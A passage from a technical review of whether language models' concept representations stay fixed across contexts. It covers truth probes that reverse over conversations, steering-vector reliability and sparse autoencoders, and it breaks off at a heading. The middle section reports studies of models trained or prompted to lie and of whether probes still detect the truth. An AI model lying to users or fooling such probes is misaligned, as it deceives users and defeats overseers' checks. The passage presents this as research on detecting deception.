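The paper calls its arguments conjectural. It proposes testing for echo features by looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their duplicates. As a possible example of duplication, it cites an early feature dictionary from Anthropic that contained one feature for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in texts about poetry, but none for prepositions in general.

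### Factuality over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested probes for factuality on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used a language model to write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and to rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", recorded the activation at the answer, and fitted a logistic regression to separate true answers from false ones. Filling in the answers let them test answers that Gemma would not have given.

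Lampinen and colleagues fitted their first probe without any preceding conversation. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. On new questions, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and a probe for ethics reversed in the same way. They suspected that these probes had learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. For the rest of the study, they therefore included opposite-day versions of the questions in the probe's training data, so that it had to recognise true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

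They summarised the results with a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe mostly prefers false answers.

This score rules out some simple explanations for a reversal. If a conversation only added a fixed vector to every activation, as a role vector would, both answers would shift equally and the difference between them would stay the same. A general shift towards "yes" would also cancel out, because "yes" is the true answer to half the questions. A negative margin therefore means that the conversation changed how the activations for true and false answers differ.

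Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. They included the second because its questions have less disputed answers. In both conversations, the margin stayed positive for general questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. This reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model.

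Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the share that matched the researchers' labels:

| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

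The probe's readings reversed only where most or all of the model's answers were also wrong.

Who had written the conversation made little difference. The margin changed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation and the researchers repeated the user's side as closely as they could. In a scripted debate between two language models, one arguing that they are conscious and the other that they are not, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back but remained below zero. The margin for general questions also fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

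Stories had much weaker effects than the conversations. After Gemma appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more effect.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. That could mean larger models adapt more, or that the smallest one follows long contexts poorly. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even without a conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for testing it further.

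The reversals also occurred with contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without labels. It looks for a direction that gives consistent readings for the two answers to a question. It often did worse than chance both on the conversation's topic and on general questions, so it was less robust than the labelled probes.

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered the model. They fitted a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether "yes" was correct, and pushed the activation along it. Without a conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say yes to the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to say no. For the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation. (Later studies have measured how much a direction's effect varies across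 many more prompts.)

The steering experiment does not show that the model uses the factuality directions, because the researchers read those directions at a later token, after the answer. They also tested only a few conversations and concepts, and they did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals. Asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

### Truth, or what the speaker believes

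Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play. The debate is their best evidence, because a lasting change in the model's knowledge would not reverse one message later. Replayed conversations also have about the same effect as live ones, which suggests that the model only has to continue a role, regardless of who wrote the earlier messages.

A more sceptical reading is that the probe never measured truth. Both readings can be right, and neither requires a direction to change between contexts. Suppose the model has one direction for "this answer is true" and another for "the character speaking here believes this answer". The two agree in ordinary contexts, and also on opposite day, because someone playing that game still knows the right answers. Training on opposite-day examples therefore stops the probe from relying on what the model is supposed to say, but not from relying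 on what the character believes.

If truth contributes 1 to a question's margin and the character's belief contributes 2, the margin is 3. When the character comes to believe in chakras, the margin for a chakra question drops to 1 − 2 = −1, while the margin for a question about sound in space stays at 3. The belief part would also change sign with each side of a debate, but it would hardly change after a story, because a storyteller need not believe the story. The truth directions that seemed to turn between layers when a model was told to lie have the same kind of explanation, with two fixed directions, one of which changes sign.

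If the truth direction survives, a probe trained on examples where truth and the character's belief differ should be able to find it. None of the probes in the study was trained on such examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a comparable test in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the correct move are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either.

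Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means every positive ranks below every negative. He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, which could look like the model hiding the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

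On rival trials, the move label is always the opposite of the truth label, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the move, which is what we would expect if the probe tracks the move.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the move. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. None of the models lied reliably in versions where they had to infer the bit. The result is therefore good evidence that a reversed probe doesn't imply lost information, but weaker evidence that Gemma 3 keeps track of the truth about chakras while playing a guru.

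In another experiment, Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 different system prompts. Scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he fitted a new probe for each prompt, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when he applied one fixed probe to all of them. On one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, though both were perfect on ally trials. A reversal between contexts can thus come entirely from refitting the probe. Refitting cannot explain the results of Lampinen and colleagues, who kept each probe fixed over the conversation.

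If role-play alone reverses truth probes, asking a model to play a historical figure should reverse them too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 personas, such as Darwin in 1882. They used false claims that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false claims that the persona would have rejected. They scaled the probe's readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

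Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to adopt a persona changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's truth scores. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05 on this scale. In a model that other fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, the scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Still, for all 15 personas, under both prompting and fine-tuning, the probe scored claims the persona would have believed above those it would have rejected.

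These results don't fit easily with those of Lampinen and colleagues. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues read statements in the user's message instead of the model's answers, but their results changed little when they moved the statements to the model's turn. Another is that the Darwin role is an obvious pretence, like a story, whereas the model speaks as itself in the other two conversations. Testing the same model in both kinds of role with the same probe could show whether this second difference matters.

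Part of the difficulty is deciding what a truth probe should detect when the model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" in practical terms as an answer that its usual assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper samples five answers to each question and keeps only questions where the assistant agrees with the facts. An answer given in character counts as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's answer. The paper also proposes training the probe on simple facts with answers that conflict with the model's instructions, much like the opposite-day examples.

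The probe's training data may matter even without role-play. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe on a model's first reply and applies it to later turns. It cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that truth signals are concentrated in the exact words of an answer and generalise poorly from one dataset to another. A change of topic could therefore weaken a truth probe, although poor generalisation alone would more likely move the margin towards zero than reverse it.

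### Layouts that form within a prompt

A conversation about chakras draws on associations the model learned in training. Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested what happens when the context defines entirely new relations. (Kiho Park, who worked on the causal inner product, is a different researcher.) They introduced the task that Wurgaft and colleagues later used for steering, in which unrelated words are placed on a grid and Llama 3.1 8B has to continue a walk between them. They also placed words on a ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours.

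For each word, the researchers averaged the activations from its occurrences among the last 50 tokens. With enough context, a plot of the first two principal components reproduced the grid or ring. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as the ring required. To measure the change without relying on plots, they calculated the Dirichlet energy,

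E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The same value would also be low if all the activations were the same, but the plots and a version with standardised activations ruled that out.

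The model's accuracy improved slowly at first and then suddenly faster, which didn't match either of two baselines for how it could have solved the task by memorizing which words had followed each other. The first baseline is the chance that a given word has already appeared in the context, which is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ for n words and a context of length l. With 50 words, that chance is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The second baseline is the chance that the word has appeared at least twice.

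That argues against the model simply memorising the answers, but a kind of copying could still produce the layout. If each activation includes a share of the previous word's vector, then a word's average activation includes some of its neighbours' vectors. Words near each other on the grid would then have similar averages even if the model had no map of the whole grid. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two accounts by mixing walks from two graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, both layouts appeared at once in perpendicular subspaces, which they think would be hard to produce by copying alone. Replacing late activations with ones from the other graph almost completely transferred the model's preference between the graphs. They conclude that the model probably infers the structure and copies recent transitions at the same time.

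Park and colleagues also tried words that already had a strong order. They shuffled the days of the week, placed them on a new ring, and showed the model pairs of neighbours. The ordinary calendar ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order. Because the calendar ring remained, a probe for it could in principle have worked with or without the new context. The same may be true of "apple" and "orange", whose old similarity disappeared from the two largest components but could have survived in smaller ones that the plots did not show.

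A model also may not be able to freely use a layout that is present in its activations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the random walks and then asked models to use the layout, either straight away or after an instruction several tokens long. The models often formed the layout but struggled to use it.

### Activations that change as a text goes on

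A model has more to keep track of as ordinary text continues. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured this by comparing activations at the same position in many texts. The intrinsic dimension of these activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, grew steadily with position in ordinary text but stayed nearly constant in artificial data designed to have the same statistics throughout.

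They also found that the activations for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Some of that would happen by chance, since in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of the variance in another random vector. The remainder is still large, which suggests that most of an activation carries over from the earlier text.

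These results are consistent with fixed feature directions, because the formula x = Σ fᵢWᵢ allows any number of features to be active at once and lets their values depend on the whole preceding text. But they conflict with assumptions behind the usual method of finding those directions. A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately, and its training applies the same penalty to each active feature wherever it occurs. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that the typical number of active features doesn't change over a text.

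Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at position t into two parts:

xₜ = x_(p,t) + x_(n,t)

1. An attention step compares the current activation with earlier ones and forms a weighted average of their features. This gives the predictable part, x_(p,t), which can have many active features.
2. A sparse autoencoder describes what is left after subtracting the predictable part. This gives the novel part, x_(n,t), which can have only a few.
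3. Training adjusts both steps so that the two parts add up to the original activation. Both use the same dictionary of directions.

The method reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations about as well as standard autoencoders did. On stories, it explained 73% of the variance, compared with 71% and 72% for the two best standard autoencoders. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64–66%. So the predictable part is large but changes slowly, and the novel part accounts for most of the change from one token to the next.

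The split brings out information that standard autoencoders tend to obscure. In the sentence "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb and "the old" is its subject, but readers usually take "the old man" as a unit at first. The predictable features grouped the words by the correct reading, while the features of standard autoencoders grouped them by the misleading one. In 50 stories with clearly separated events, the predictable features were also much more similar within an event than between events.

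Some of this smoothness comes from the method, because an average over earlier tokens can change only gradually. But the method's design does not determine where one event ends and the next begins, so the match with the events in the stories is better evidence than the smoothness. The method also shows that an analysis can take account of context without giving up fixed directions, since it keeps one fixed dictionary.

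### What stays the same

Some features transfer well from isolated words to full sentences. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) gave four language models single words without context and recorded only whether each activation coordinate was positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they found the coordinates whose signs best distinguished 50 example words from the rest of the vocabulary. They scored each new word by the share of these coordinates that had the expected sign.

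On isolated words, the scores separated members of a concept from other words almost perfectly, with an average AUC of at least 0.998 in the later layers. On 25,600 tokens of running text, the AUC was still between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model. Only about 58% of coordinates kept their sign, compared with the 50% expected by chance, but those that changed sign had small values and did not meet the threshold for inclusion in a feature.

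They also tested words with two meanings, only one of which belonged to the concept. In 69–83% of cases, the word scored higher in a context where it had that meaning. When context matters, the feature's value should change in this way while the direction used to read it stays fixed. If the scores had been identical in both contexts, the feature would have been stable but would have identified a word's spelling instead of its meaning.

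Reversing the signs that identified a concept made the model less likely to produce related words, but setting them to the expected values did not make it more likely to do so. To bring a concept into the text, Nalagatla and colleagues had to use an almost entirely different set of coordinates. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* suggests that reading and writing might differ in this way.

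Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how far context moves a word. They gave 23 models about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", and in five others that drew attention to, for example, its category or the feelings it evokes. The displacement of a word w in context τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

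where r is the activation and τ₀ is the neutral sentence. If context acted purely as a role vector, every word would have the same displacement.

No single direction explained more than 15% of the variation in the displacements. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less. But the paper's measure of spread implies that a typical displacement was only 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas random directions would be nearly perpendicular to it. A large part of each displacement was therefore common to all the words, which is what a role vector would produce, and the rest depended on the word.

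The word-specific part was partly consistent across models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between displacements in one model to predict the displacements of unseen words in another, and the predictions were significantly better than chance. If "grief" and "regret" move in similar directions in one model, they tend to do so in others, even though the models' coordinates have nothing in common. This suggests that the changes follow regular patterns that researchers could learn to correct for. But the consistency is between models, so it does not guarantee that a probe fitted in one context will work in another.

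How much a direction differs between two contexts can depend on the model. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) put the same text before each of 80 object names, then repeated this with other texts. One text asked whether the object is found in the desert. Another was about a man named Bob who "rode a desert animal in Egypt". For each text, they used as the direction the difference between the average activations for objects to which the model answered yes and those to which it answered no. The desert and Bob directions were almost perpendicular in Llama 3.1 8B (cosine −0.04) but overlapped substantially in Gemma 2 9B (0.47).

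All the directions separated objects left out of the fitting, with AUCs from 0.83 to 0.95, so the low cosine in Llama is not due to a direction being just noise. But the desert direction also distinguished a camel from a lizard, the contrast that the story about Bob was meant to capture, so two perpendicular directions can support some of the same distinctions.

Llama's desert direction was closer to the direction for a similar question about the ocean (0.43) than to the one from the Bob text, although few objects belong in both places. This may be because questions with similar wording share a direction for the answer "yes", since LeVi and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the last layer, where the model is about to answer. The question in the Bob text is also about something different from the desert question. To show that context changes a single feature's direction,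 an experiment would have to keep the question's wording the same and vary only the surrounding text.

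## Pushing along one direction in different contexts

A steering vector changes an activation that later layers then process, so its effect on the output depends on those layers as well as on what the vector encodes. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering vector made Gemma more likely to say yes before a conversation about chakras and less likely afterwards. The conversation may have changed the direction in which the model represents the concept, or the direction may have stayed the same while later layers used it differently. Only the first explanation conflicts with the LRH.

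### From a push to a change in probability

Adding a vector v to an activation h shifts the logits by amounts that depend on h, because the later layers are non-linear. If they were all linear, the shift would be the same in every text. For a small v, the shift is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation, evaluated at h. Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of matrix to approximate factual relations. J varies from text to text because, for example, a ReLU neuron contributes to J only in texts where it is active.

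Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derived a formula for how much a small push promotes a concept:

1. Choose the words that express the concept, and let rᵢ be 1 for those words and 0 for all others. The concept's probability is P = Σ rᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of word i.
2. The push changes the logits by u = Jv.
3. Softmax turns these shifts into changes in probability, Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σ pⱼuⱼ is the average shift, weighted by the current probabilities. A word gains only if its logit rises by more than this average.
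4. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives ΔP ≈ Σ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū), which is the covariance of r and u under the probabilities p.
5. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ(u) · σ(r) · corr(r, u).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity, σ(u), measures how unevenly the push shifts the logits of likely words. If it shifted them all equally, no probability would change. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when the concept has a probability of 50%, about 0.1 when the probability is 1%, and close to zero when the concept is almost certain. Alignment, corr(r, u), lies between −1 and 1 and measures whether the words that gain probability are the concept's words.

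Suppose that the vocabulary has three words and the concept is "warm". A push raises the logit of "warm" by 0.1 and that of "hot" by 0.2. We apply it in a text about winter and in a text about a desert:

| Word | Shift in logit | Winter, before | Winter, after | Desert, before | Desert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.1 | 30% | 31.5% | 30% | 28.5% |
| hot | 0.2 | 10% | 11.6% | 60% | 62.9% |
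| cold | 0 | 60% | 56.9% | 10% | 8.6% |

The average shift is 0.05 in the winter text and 0.15 in the desert text, so the shift for "warm" is above average in winter and below average in the desert. Both texts have a capacity of 0.067 and a responsiveness of 0.46, but the alignment is 0.49 in winter and −0.49 in the desert. The push therefore has opposite effects on "warm" in the two texts, even though it shifts the logits identically. In a real network, J usually changes between texts too, which can also change the effect.

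### Three factors in four models

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had a language model complete openings like "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. A concept's words were the tokens that appeared in its completions but never in the neutral ones. They took the concept's direction to be either the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text or the weights of a linear probe.

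You can calculate the capacity of any direction v without making the push, using the formula √(vᵀGv), where G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the matrix form of step 3. For pushes in 64 random directions and at 14 strengths, this calculation closely predicted the overall change in the output probabilities.

The eigenvalues λ of G show how sensitivity is spread across directions. The effective number of sensitive directions is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals n when n directions share the sensitivity equally. Its median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, about 1% of the available dimensions. The number was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones. The sensitive directions also varied from text to text. Softmax accounts for some of this concentration. If only three words have a real chance of coming next, there are only two independent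 ways to change their probabilities, however many dimensions the activation has. The low numbers therefore don't imply that an activation holds only a few dozen features.

To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva increased the strength of the push and tracked which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave the same result, so the text, more than the direction, limits which tokens gain probability. This limit is loose, since 2.5% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

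Within one prompt, one of the three factors can also be high at a word where another is low. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva calculated how much a push along the direction for green would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. Capacity was highest at the last word of the prompt, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The calculated effect of pushing was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last word.

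The main experiment pushed along a concept's direction at one of the last eight positions in 16,000 passages of web text, then measured the concept's probability at the end. It compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it, so that the push made the concept less likely. The reversal nearly follows from the definition of alignment, because alignment is a correlation and its bottom quarter can include negative values. The two reductions are more informative, because they show that a formula derived for tiny pushes still describes larger ones.

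### The best push in each text

Since alignment varies, the most effective direction for a concept may vary as well. Shafran and Geva estimated it separately for each text as

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr,

where λ is now a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. They did this at many positions in eight neutral texts per concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they were more alike, and more alike than the best directions for different concepts, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

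Two directions can have low cosine similarity and still have similar effects, so the researchers also tested the best direction from one text in another. It achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers. A single steering vector is therefore far from the best choice in most texts.

The best direction, v*, can change between contexts simply because different next words are plausible, so the change does not show that the model's representation of the concept moves. For geographic locations, "Paris" may be a plausible next word in one text and "coast" in another, and raising the probability of one takes a push in a different direction from raising the probability of the other. The formula for v* includes the response of the later layers, the current output probabilities and the list of concept words, but no term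 for how the activation encodes the concept.

### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

A linear probe may use any direction that separates its training examples, including directions that later layers don't use. Shafran and Geva therefore averaged G over many texts, kept the 128 directions with the highest average capacity, and trained new probes, which they call causal probes, using only these directions. A language model scored the steered text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes raised the median combined score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Causal probes detected the concept with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

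A simpler method, the difference between average activations, often steered about as well as the causal probes, which makes the gains less impressive. Its directions already had 90% more capacity than random ones, while those of ordinary probes had 38% more. The restriction therefore seems mainly to fix a weakness of probes. It also shows that the sensitive directions are partly shared across texts, since otherwise averaging G would not have helped.

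Another improvement was to keep the direction fixed and change where to push. Before generating each new token, Shafran and Geva used the formula to predict the effect of pushing at every earlier position, then pushed only at the quarter of positions with the best predicted effects. This beat pushing at a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, by 44.2% on average. Pushing at the worst quarter was 15.5% worse than pushing at a random quarter.

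### Steering vectors that work backwards

Calculating J for every text takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to know beforehand which steering vectors will fail. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs in the activations used to build the vectors. The thesis covers 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each of 250 questions, Braun recorded the activation of Llama 2 7B Chat after the answer that matched the behaviour and after the answer that didn't. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations. On 500 other questions, Braun measured how adding this vector changed the logit of the matching answer relative to the other one.

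On average the vectors worked, but for about a third of questions they moved the logits the wrong way, which does not always change the model's answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 behaviours. A push unrelated to the behaviour might be expected to move the logits the wrong way for about 50% of questions. Tan and colleagues had reported similar failures in 2024 and found that mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer in two different models.

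Two measurements predicted which behaviours would be unreliable:

- Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it.
- Separability is the distance between the averages for matching and non-matching answers along the steering vector, divided by the typical spread within each group.

When either was higher, steering had a larger average effect and went the wrong way less often. The lengths of the individual differences varied by a similar amount for all behaviours, relative to the average length, so this variation did not explain the failures.

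Agreement was modest even for the most steerable behaviours, whose individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable behaviours, they were more than four times as long. If the differences for a behaviour all have about the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a short paper on the same experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. In the thesis, Braun goes further and suggests that the representation is often non-linear, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational. A fixed direction could also produce low agreement, because the difference between two answers contains everything that distinguishes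 them, including which letter the model chose. If the behaviour contributes a fixed vector of length 1 and everything else contributes a perpendicular vector of length 4 that changes with each question, the cosine between each difference and the fixed vector is 1/√17, or 0.24. Averaging 250 such differences would recover the behaviour's direction quite accurately, but the resulting steering vector would be short, and other effects could easily hide its small benefit.

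Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. The cosine between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type of prompt was clearly best, and the share of questions that moved the wrong way stayed between 29% and 43%. Adding instructions or examples made the individual differences agree more but did not make steering more reliable. One possible reason is that repeating the same instructions in every prompt adds the same component to every difference, even if that component has little to do with the behaviour.

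Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the two kinds of answer with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that these behaviours have a linear direction that averaging missed, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points.

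### A changed representation or a changed response

Evidence that a representation changes has to come from the activations themselves, before later layers act on them. Such evidence includes directional agreement, separability and tests of a probe in a new context. These measurements can suggest that one direction does not fit every text, but Braun's results don't distinguish a changing direction from a fixed one mixed with other differences. Testing the second reading requires keeping the direction fixed and measuring its effects in different texts.

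Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran this test on Gemma 2 2B by removing individual SAE features, each in up to 64 contexts, and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of a fixed vector from the activation. They selected some of the features for being active in at least 90% of the examples of a task in which the model had to find the answer in the prompt, for example by copying the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. In a task that required matching words to labels, removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

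Even so, only 3 of the 239 features selected in this way shifted the logits in one consistent direction. Another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the study's categories. We should expect copying features to have varied effects, because a feature that means "repeat what came next last time" has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

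Hoang and colleagues also examined features involved in recalling which country a city is in, which could plausibly have more consistent effects. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 had a single direction of effect, though between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure. This result is harder to interpret because the selection was so broad. In one SAE it included 12,900 of about 65,000 features, too many for all of them to be about countries.

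In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied a case in which the correct effect of steering is known. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal encoding of this bit but left the written text unchanged. The model then predicted the next bit as if the flipped value were real in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after edits in random subspaces of the same size. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed as the rules required.

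The edit had different effects because the model was computing with a bit whose meaning stayed the same. Variable effects can be a sign that a model uses a feature properly. But this model had learned to write out its state, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary language models store variables in this form.

Shafran and Geva's results also fit the second reading. One fixed probe per concept classified about 94% of examples correctly, while pushing along a fixed direction for the same concept could promote or suppress it, depending on the text. But the study tested the probes on completions of short, similar openings and applied the pushes in more varied web text. A stricter test would apply the same probe and the same push in the same pair of contexts. If the probe worked in both and the push's effect reversed, the cause would lie in the later layers. If the probe failed as well,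 the researcher would still have to check whether it had been detecting a different feature from the start, as some truth probes may have done.

Even when pushing along a direction changes a model's output as intended, the result is also weak evidence about how the model normally represents the concept. In a second experiment, Shih and colleagues gave models worked examples of a task, such as pairs of English and Spanish words, but shuffled the answers so the pairs no longer matched. At one layer, they then added a steering vector built from attention-head outputs on unshuffled prompts. The vectors that restored the right answers were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to the length of that difference, they had little effect. Replacing the activation at that layer with the one from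 the correct prompt also had less than 2% of the effect it had when the researchers repeated the replacement at every later layer.

The effective vectors therefore did not work by recreating the model's usual activation at that layer. In Qwen, several other structured vectors of the same length also worked, whereas in Llama the effect was more specific to the task's own vector. Shih and colleagues tested each model on one task, chosen because steering worked well on it, so the results do not show how often other steering vectors need such an exaggerated push.

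## How well sparse autoencoders recover what models represent

Probes and steering vectors each test one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. An SAE tests the LRH more broadly because it has to rebuild every activation from one fixed dictionary of directions. But accurate reconstruction does not prove the LRH. Enough directions can approximate any curve, so the SAE's directions may be only fragments of the features that the model uses.

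### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a more general formula than the LRH:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each term is a point on a different shape, such as the circle of weekdays or a surface of colours, and only a few of the many shapes contribute to any one activation. If every shape is a ray from the origin, the formula becomes x = Σ fᵢWᵢ, so the LRH is a special case. The contributions from different shapes are still added together, but stronger and weaker versions of a feature no longer have to lie on the same ray.

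Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1. An SAE can reconstruct these points exactly in at least two ways. It can use the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which include opposites because its coefficients cannot be negative. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), then needs two active directions. It can also use seven directions, one pointing at each day, so that every day needs only one. The first solution uses fewer dictionary entries, but the second keeps fewer directions active at a time.

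In the first solution, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of directions spans the whole shape. In the second, tiling, each direction covers one stretch of the shape, as the ten features for Haiku's character count do. They also describe dilution, a form of tiling in which many overlapping directions are active at every point and no small group accounts for the shape.

They proved a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose that a curve lies in a k-dimensional subspace, that k directions in the dictionary span exactly that subspace, and that the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. Then, if the SAE reconstructs the curve accurately, an ideal method for choosing coefficients can reconstruct it about as accurately from those k directions alone. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve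 in six dimensions, such as Haiku's character-count curve. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a dictionary, or that a real SAE's encoder will choose the right coefficients.

### Artificial shapes and real ones

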